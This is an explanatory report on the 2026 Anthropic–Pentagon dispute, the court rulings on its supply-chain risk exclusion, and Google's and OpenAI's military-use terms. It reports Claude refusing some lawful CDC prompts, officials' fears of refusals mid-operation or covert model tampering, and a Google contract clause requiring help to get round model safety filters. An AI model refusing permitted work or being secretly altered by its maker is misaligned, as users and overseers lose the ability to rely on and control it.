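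From 4 December to 4 March, Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout, but the public exchanges were sharper. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

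Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which means finding that it endangers national security and shutting it out of defence work.

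| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access that the Pentagon wants |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for agencies such as the Department of War |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and tells military contractors to end all business with Anthropic |
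| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memorandum on the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here"; Anthropic receives the letter of designation |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues |

Hegseth announced the result before Michael had written the analysis meant to support it. Michael was still negotiating a contract with the company he had just called hostile. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

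### The two limits and the reasons for them

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the talks. It kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and gave a different reason for each.

On weapons, Amodei argued Claude was not reliable enough. The company says in its brief that an error could contribute to the death of US service members or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

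The weapons limit therefore looks much like a reliability rule, because a reliable enough model would remove Amodei's stated objection. The surveillance limit is closer to a limit on the use itself, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance more effective and strengthen the objection. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping either limit would contradict the values on which its founders built the company, so it might have kept the weapons limit even for a better model.

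Neither limit covered most military uses of AI. The weapons limit did not clearly apply to the targeting work for which US forces reportedly used Claude in Iran, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans.

### Why Anthropic could not enforce them

The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene.

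The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had it, so the limits depended on officers and government lawyers choosing to honour the contract. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to compile files on everyone who attended a protest, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak, and could then have sued or declined to supply the next model.

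Michael at first warned the court, in a declaration of 17 March, that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he warned only of hidden changes in a future version, and by the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

Training is harder to dismiss, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court found that training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic has no access afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin noted, however, that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model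 on realistic prompts before they approve it. These tests should catch a broad refusal but could easily miss a rare one.

### Exclusion or compulsion

At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth also threatened that, instead of excluding Anthropic, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

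Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because using the Act would require the government to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while designating the company means treating it as a danger. She saw the same contradiction in Michael's email of 4 March and in the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

The two threats make more sense as bargaining, since each gave Anthropic a reason to sign. Michael's memorandum described a hostile company that might tamper with its own model, and nobody who believed that would want to force the same company to build models for classified networks. The threats would have been compatible if the Pentagon had said only that it depended too heavily on a company whose terms it disliked, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that cannot do without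 it.

Exclusion left Anthropic free to refuse but made refusal expensive, whereas compulsion would have removed the choice and moved the United States much closer to state direction of its AI industry. Hegseth did not carry out the threat of compulsion, so Lin did not have to decide whether the Act can force an AI company to drop a limit on use.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the operation. This second-hand account doesn't specify Claude's role, which could have ranged from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

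Lin's order describes an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, asking a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael presented this as a reason for distrust. Lin found nothing to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, doubted the legality or morality of the use, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it. The episode may concern the Maduro raid, but the order does not mention Maduro or otherwise establish a connection.

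The appeals judges seem to have understood the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, at least if both concern the same operation, because he wrote that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use the company had questioned. If Claude did help to capture Maduro, there is so far no good evidence that this broke either limit.

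### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, decide how the armed forces fight within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A commander has to know in advance that a tool will perform every lawful task, because a refusal during an operation could cost lives.
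4. The military should therefore buy only from suppliers that accept all lawful uses.

Amodei accepts the first premise, writing on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He rejects the second, and the best reply to it is that every seller decides what to sell. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for more than a year and was free to leave, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

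Michael does have one piece of evidence for something more like a veto. He says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role. If Michael's account is right, the offer was probably meant as a concession, but it would be worse for commanders than a flat prohibition, which they could at least plan around.

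The third premise is the strongest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses. Anthropic can answer that Amodei knew of no operation its limits had obstructed, and that a contract cannot make a deployed model stop working. This is only a partial answer, because an officer who respects the contract will hold back even if the software would have worked. But whatever the contract allows, a commander also can't be certain of a model that makes too many mistakes to fire weapons safely.

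Even if all four points hold, they justify ending a contract but not barring the company from unrelated business with other firms. Thayer himself grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its work.

Michael has since described a much wider refusal. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about his CNBC interview of 20 November, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. If they do, the Pentagon's case would be much stronger, since many defence contractors do that work. But Lin found that Anthropic was still refusing only two uses by the end of the talks. Michael may have been interpreting those two uses broadly or referring to the company's standard terms.

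Anthropic argues that a model's maker should be able to withhold it from both uses. The company trains and tests Claude, so it knows where the model fails, and in autonomous warfare such failures can kill people. In surveillance, a use can be lawful and still do serious harm, because the law was written before software could piece together a person's life from scattered records.

The Pentagon can reply that it also has relevant knowledge, since it tests each model independently of Anthropic and knows details of missions that Anthropic cannot see. On this view, a maker has a duty to warn the buyer of what it knows, and the buyer then decides. This argument is less persuasive because the Pentagon is cutting its testing staff and hurrying new models into use.

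On surveillance, the best reply to Anthropic is that Congress should close gaps in the law, not a company nobody elected. Anthropic can answer that it only declined to take part and left Congress and everyone else free to act. The strength of that answer depends on whether the military has other suppliers. Michael admitted that in early 2026 it had little choice on its classified networks, and a refusal by an indispensable supplier is close to a veto. Once the military has other suppliers, a refusal is much easier to defend as an ordinary business decision, but it also protects far fewer people. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

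This leads to a criticism of both sides, that Americans' privacy should not depend on a company's choice. The people whom the surveillance limit protected had no part in the contract and no way to enforce it. Anthropic could have traded the limit away without consulting them, in the same talks where it gave up most of the others. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, and a court could apply it. The Senate's defence bill for 2027, which includes a limit on domestic tracking, would go some way towards this. The criticism doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse, since a weak protection may be better than none while Congress deliberates. But a court victory for Anthropic would secure only the company's right to keep the limit, without giving anyone else a right to the protection.

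### What the refusal cost

Hegseth cancelled the $200 million agreement. Within about a week, the Treasury and several other civilian agencies had stopped using Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. These are the company's own forecasts, and the full loss could not occur because on 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. The appeals judges, who left the parallel exclusion in force in April, wrote of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm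 to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The exclusion does not seem to have deterred investors. Adevărul reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price that day. It also repeats the company's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. A company this large, whose customers are mostly elsewhere, can lose that much business and still attract investors. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts could hardly have taken the same risk, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models also face legal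 risk and disruption while the exclusion stands.

Anthropic does not appear to have changed its position. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that the company still refused what the Pentagon needed, and that his department was not using Claude for "war activities".

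However, the break was never complete. Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos for cyber defence in the spring, and Amodei discussed further cooperation with White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying the model around the same time.

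## The court rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

After Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, Hegseth excluded the company under two separate statutes on 3 March 2026. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won most of the San Francisco case in August and lost the Washington case in September. Neither court is above the other, so both results stand. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to the rest of the government.

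### Why there were two cases

Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack military networks through a global supply chain. The statute lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems. An excludedaccompany can sue in a federal district court, as it would over most government decisions, but the statute bars courts from reviewing some actions when the government limits what it discloses about them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that this bar might protect only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways around it. The bar did not stop the case. The government filed its whole record publicly, and Judge Lin ruled on the merits.

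The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and any executive agency can use it. An excluded company has 60 days from the notice to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit directly, as Lawfare explains. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon chose the 2018 Act over ordinary procurement channels and describes the Act as rarely used. The appeals judges therefore had almost no precedent.

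Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The two statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Military statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product |
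| To what end | To spy on the system or degrade how it works | To spy on the product or interfere with how it works |
| What the supplier loses | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts with the agency that excludes it |
| Which court reviews it | A district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost, 25 September |

Both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious additions, and neither mentions a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. But the 2018 Act does not require an adversary, and its word "manipulate" is looser than "subvert" in the other definition. The Pentagon's case was therefore always likely to be stronger under that Act.

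### The injunction of March

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending three measures until a court decides the case. They were Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, and the designation under the military statute. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

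The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth acted. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left the department free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

The government's lawyers had already given up much of what Hegseth announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. A contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately objected. These statements made the designation look much less damaging but also made it harder to see what danger it addressed, because if Anthropic might poison its models, code that Claude wrote for a weapons system should worry the Pentagon too.

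The government appealed Lin's injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### The refusal of a stay in April

Meanwhile, Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while the court reviewed it. On 8 April three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused. A court facing such a request considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later ruling can repair, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but did not resolve them, and based their decision on the balance of harms alone.

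In its order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's harm as mainly financial. The judges accepted that some of it was irreparable, because the company could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. But Amodei had said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, and the judges saw no sign that the dispute had silenced him.

Against this, the judges weighed the effect on the military, writing that a suspension would make it "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a significant conflict. They noted that Anthropic had barred uses the Pentagon considered essential, that the military relied on the company for updated models, and that the two had recently disagreed about what the existing terms allowed. They also noted how far relations had deteriorated, citing Amodei's description of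 the department's statements as "just straight up lies".

This reasoning assumes that suspending the exclusion would have kept the military using Claude. Lin's injunction, issued 13 days earlier, suggests that the military could still have stopped, because a court can lift a designation without requiring anyone to buy Claude. The judges' concern makes more sense for contractors, who could have kept using Claude in Pentagon work until the department changed their contracts.

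The war also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep Claude temporarily. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying the model for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

The judges did agree to hear the case quickly. They set argument for 19 May and told both sides to address whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivering them. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company believes the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose opinions the government dislikes.

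### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Roger Parloff reported for Lawfare that both sides agreed the San Francisco case was ready for a final decision on the written record. Lin's judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California deals first with retaliation. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

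The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people, but argued that a disagreement over contract terms is not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation.

On the harder question of why it acted, the government claimed that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for three main reasons. First, Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Second, the military had worked under the same two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. Third, the government's lawyers maintained that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which implied that signing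 the contract would not have prevented the exclusion.

Lin also relied on timing, which is weaker evidence. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and explained his objections in the same public statement on 26 February, so the punishment the next day could have been for the refusal or for the public objections. The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence, because a department that only wanted different contract terms had no need to forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, and nothing in the dispute explains why housing or treasury officials had to stop using Claude.

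Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because ordering a boycott goes beyond a customer's power to end a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

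The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to hear a person out before it takes away something to which they have a right. Lin found that the measures had damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that, unless there is a specific need for urgency, the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer it.

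A hearing could have changed the result for Anthropic, because Michael mainly feared that the company might interfere with a model already in use, which it cannot do. Lin accepted that many designations need no prior hearing because the matter is urgent or the target is a foreign actor without constitutional rights, but she found that neither reason applied here.

**Statutory authority.** Lin interpreted the military statute as targeting covert acts such as hiding malicious code. In 2012 the Pentagon itself had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that under the government's reading, a vendor could become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms.

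Hegseth had also skipped the safeguards that Congress required instead of a hearing. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is available, and must tell the relevant committees of Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote this one. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because Michael wrote the assessment after Hegseth had announced the result.

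The government asked Lin to disregard Hegseth's order to contractors rather than defend it, arguing that he could not have meant what he wrote. She refused because he had never withdrawn the order and the department could enforce it quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

Anthropic lost its claim that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected it because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing, and because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She still blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order, because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. She did not hold that a president may never give such an order, so one issued for a better reason and through a fair procedure would be harder to challenge. The government also won for agencies, such as NASA,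 that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and granted a permanent injunction, leaving its terms to a separate order. She thought the injunction was necessary because setting aside the designation would not stop agencies from resuming Trump's boycott or the government from retaliating in some new way. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because it had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

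The rulings do not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling lets it end its contracts by lawful means. Anthropic won protection from punishment for its two limits, but those limits do not legally bind the Pentagon.

### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas saying that the model remained unpredictable. Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. The judges divided the same way in September, when Katsas wrote the opinion for the court and Henderson dissented.

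According to a detailed account by the law firm Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the 2018 Act in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It found sufficient evidence in Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the claim that Anthropic had said an operation would break its terms. The majority also thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

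The majority held that under the 2018 Act a product can be a supply-chain risk because of what it might do, whatever its maker intends. It accepted Lin's view that the military statute requires a bad motive, and it did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. The two courts therefore largely agree about Anthropic's honesty, and they reached opposite results partly because they applied different statutes.

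According to Steptoe, Henderson would have held the exclusion unlawful because she thought the 2018 Act requires the same malice as the military statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the Act's definition, but that would have been a reason to join the majority. Steptoe's account also fits her criticism at oral argument.

The text partly supports each side. "Any person" plainly covers a well-meaning American company. But "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often read a general word in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, manipulation means deliberate interference, and a model that sometimes refuses a prompt is only a defective product.

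If unpredictability is enough under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it likes, because every large AI model is unpredictable. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The evidence specific to Anthropic, which the majority could cite in reply, is thin. For example, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

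Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority agreed that the company had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against it, but saw no connection between the speech and the action. It regarded the dispute as contractual. In its view, the department removed Anthropic because the company rejected a term the department considered essential, and would have been entitled to do so even if Amodei had never spoken in public.

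This is the sharpest disagreement between the courts, though they were judging somewhat different conduct. Lin considered a presidential boycott, an order to private companies, and posts attacking Anthropic's ideology. The exclusion under the 2018 Act covered only work for the Pentagon, which is much closer to what a disappointed customer might do. But Michael's complaint about Anthropic's conduct in the press was part of the Pentagon's case for excluding the company, and it is difficult to see why the Pentagon would need it for a purely contractual decision.

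On due process, the majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly, given its reasons and then allowed the company a fair chance to contest them. Anthropic told the court that it received the notice on 4 March but the determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. The company received the department's decision on reconsideration in June. The majority therefore accepted a chance to respond after the exclusion had taken effect, whereas Lin required one beforehand.

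### Deference in wartime

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security, but they differed on what the government had to show. Lin was willing to trust the Pentagon's expert predictions if it gave a reason to suspect sabotage, and she found that it had given none. The appeals court required only a reasonable fear that the model would fail when soldiers relied on it.

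The war mattered most in April, when the judges had to decide who should bear the risk while the case went on. The September ruling will have a longer-lasting effect because its rule that ambiguities favour the government is based on national security in general, so the Pentagon could use it just as well in peacetime.

Politics alone does not explain the difference. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

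Former service secretaries and former senior national-security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google and 149 former judges. The docket lists only one outside brief for the government. Even Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote it, agrees with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". In September the appeals court reviewed the exclusion, but under a standard that few exclusions are likely to fail.

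### What remains in force

| Measure | Court result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred the agencies that acted on it from carrying it out | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Lin set it aside | Blocked |
| Designation under the military statute | Lin set it aside | Blocked |
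| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force for Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's judgment. The full D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December on Anthropic's October request for a rehearing, which the government opposes. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the lack of precedent give Anthropic a better chance than most petitioners.

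Lin's judgment does little to help Anthropic inside the Pentagon, because the exclusion under the 2018 Act still keeps the company out of national security systems. The limits of that exclusion are still unclear. Steptoe notes that the department has not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that contractors are barred from using Claude on certain systems even outside Pentagon work, which may go further than the Act allows. Cautious contractors will probably stop using Claude before these limits are settled.

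### What the courts protected

Lin protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its right to criticise the government. The protection for civilian business is less secure than it looks, because any agency can use the 2018 Act and the D.C. Circuit has made the Act's requirements easier to meet. An agency that excluded Anthropic would still have to show some risk in its own use of Claude, and Lin's injunction would make it dangerous to cite the company's opinions as a reason.

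No court protected a limit on how the military uses AI. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from a company that accepts every lawful use, and the D.C. Circuit went further and let it exclude a company for refusing some of those uses. Anthropic can keep its two limits only if it gives up Pentagon work, including subcontracts.

Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or AI surveillance of Americans are lawful. Anthropic had not asked them to, because its claims concerned its own treatment. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not permit any AI surveillance that is unconstitutional, but the military's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge whether it is, and they will do so in secret. The people under surveillance would be best placed to challenge it in court, but they may never learn of it.

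Under the two rulings, other AI companies can criticise the Pentagon in public fairly safely, but refusing its terms is expensive. A company that cares mainly about defence revenue therefore has a strong incentive to accept "all lawful uses" and keep its reservations out of the contract.

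## How Google, OpenAI and other suppliers changed their limits on military use

Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude and lost its Pentagon work. How much this restrained the US military depended on what other suppliers would accept. Google and OpenAI had once published broader bans than Anthropic's, but both had dropped them before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began. By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks for any lawful use.

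### Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes this analysis as part of the targeting process, although Google said at the time that its software was only for non-offensive uses.

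When Google's staff learned of the contract in 2018, they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". More than 3,100 employees had signed it by April, according to The New York Times, and the total later reached about 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract, reportedly worth about $9 million, expire in 2019.

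Pichai published a set of AI principles the same month, pledging that Google would not design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge was a limit on use, because it applied however well a weapon worked, but it left Google free to help the armed forces with other things, such as cybersecurity and training. Nobody outside Google could enforce it. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

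Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the decision in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

This argument is a reasonable case for working with democratic armed forces, but the old principles already allowed that. It doesn't explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons, unless one also assumes that rivals will build them and that democracies can't keep up without Google's help. The argument is even weaker for surveillance, because a rival's spying on its own citizens gives a democracy no reason to do the same. Google's current principles include human oversight and alignment with international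 law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

### What Google agreed to in 2026

In late April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Hours later, the news site The Information reported that Google had already signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*).

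The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". It also says they "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A binding term would normally use "shall not", and "appropriate" is as vague here as it is in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the restriction on autonomous weapons includes target selection. But the restriction applies only where human oversight is lacking, so it would not stop officers from using Gemini to suggest targets.

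The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that this obliges Google to remove safeguards that block lawful government uses. For example, if Gemini refused to compile files on protesters from purchased data, and government lawyers considered the task legal, Google would have to help the government get round the refusal.

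A Google spokesperson gave logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity as examples of the company's government work, but the contract doesn't limit the Pentagon to these uses.

Google still turns down some military projects. In February it left a Pentagon prize competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So Google can choose what it builds specially for the military, but it has very little say over how the military uses the general-purpose models it supplies.

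### OpenAI from a ban on military use to "all lawful purposes"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had removed the general ban on military use. The policy still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

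OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines that are broader than the restrictions in the contract. The red lines rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

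OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human ...". But no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that attack without further human input. The clause therefore forbids only what other rules already forbid, though it gives OpenAI the right to end the contract if the military breaks those rules.

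OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the government cannot loosen the terms by changing those laws or policies. The published text supports this reading best on testing, where it cites the directive's requirements by their date, 25 January 2023, while the clause on human control contains no date. If the government accepts OpenAI's reading, any use of OpenAI's models in a weapon would still have to meet the 2023 testing standard, even after the revision that Trump ordered in June.

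OpenAI also maintains a technical barrier by providing its models only through the cloud and not on devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that large language models are still too big and slow to run on something like a drone, so the barrier restricts the military little for now. It also doesn't affect targeting software, which can run on a distant server and send its suggestions to an officer.

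OpenAI's original contract with the Pentagon ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. On 2 March they added a clause prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets the government buy such data and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance. The new clause therefore appears to prohibit some uses that the law allows.

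OpenAI's new contract language on surveillance of Americans has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for the military to collect information about Americans while watching somebody else. The language also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might read as permitting whatever the law permits. Because OpenAI has published only part of the contract, Bullock warns that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

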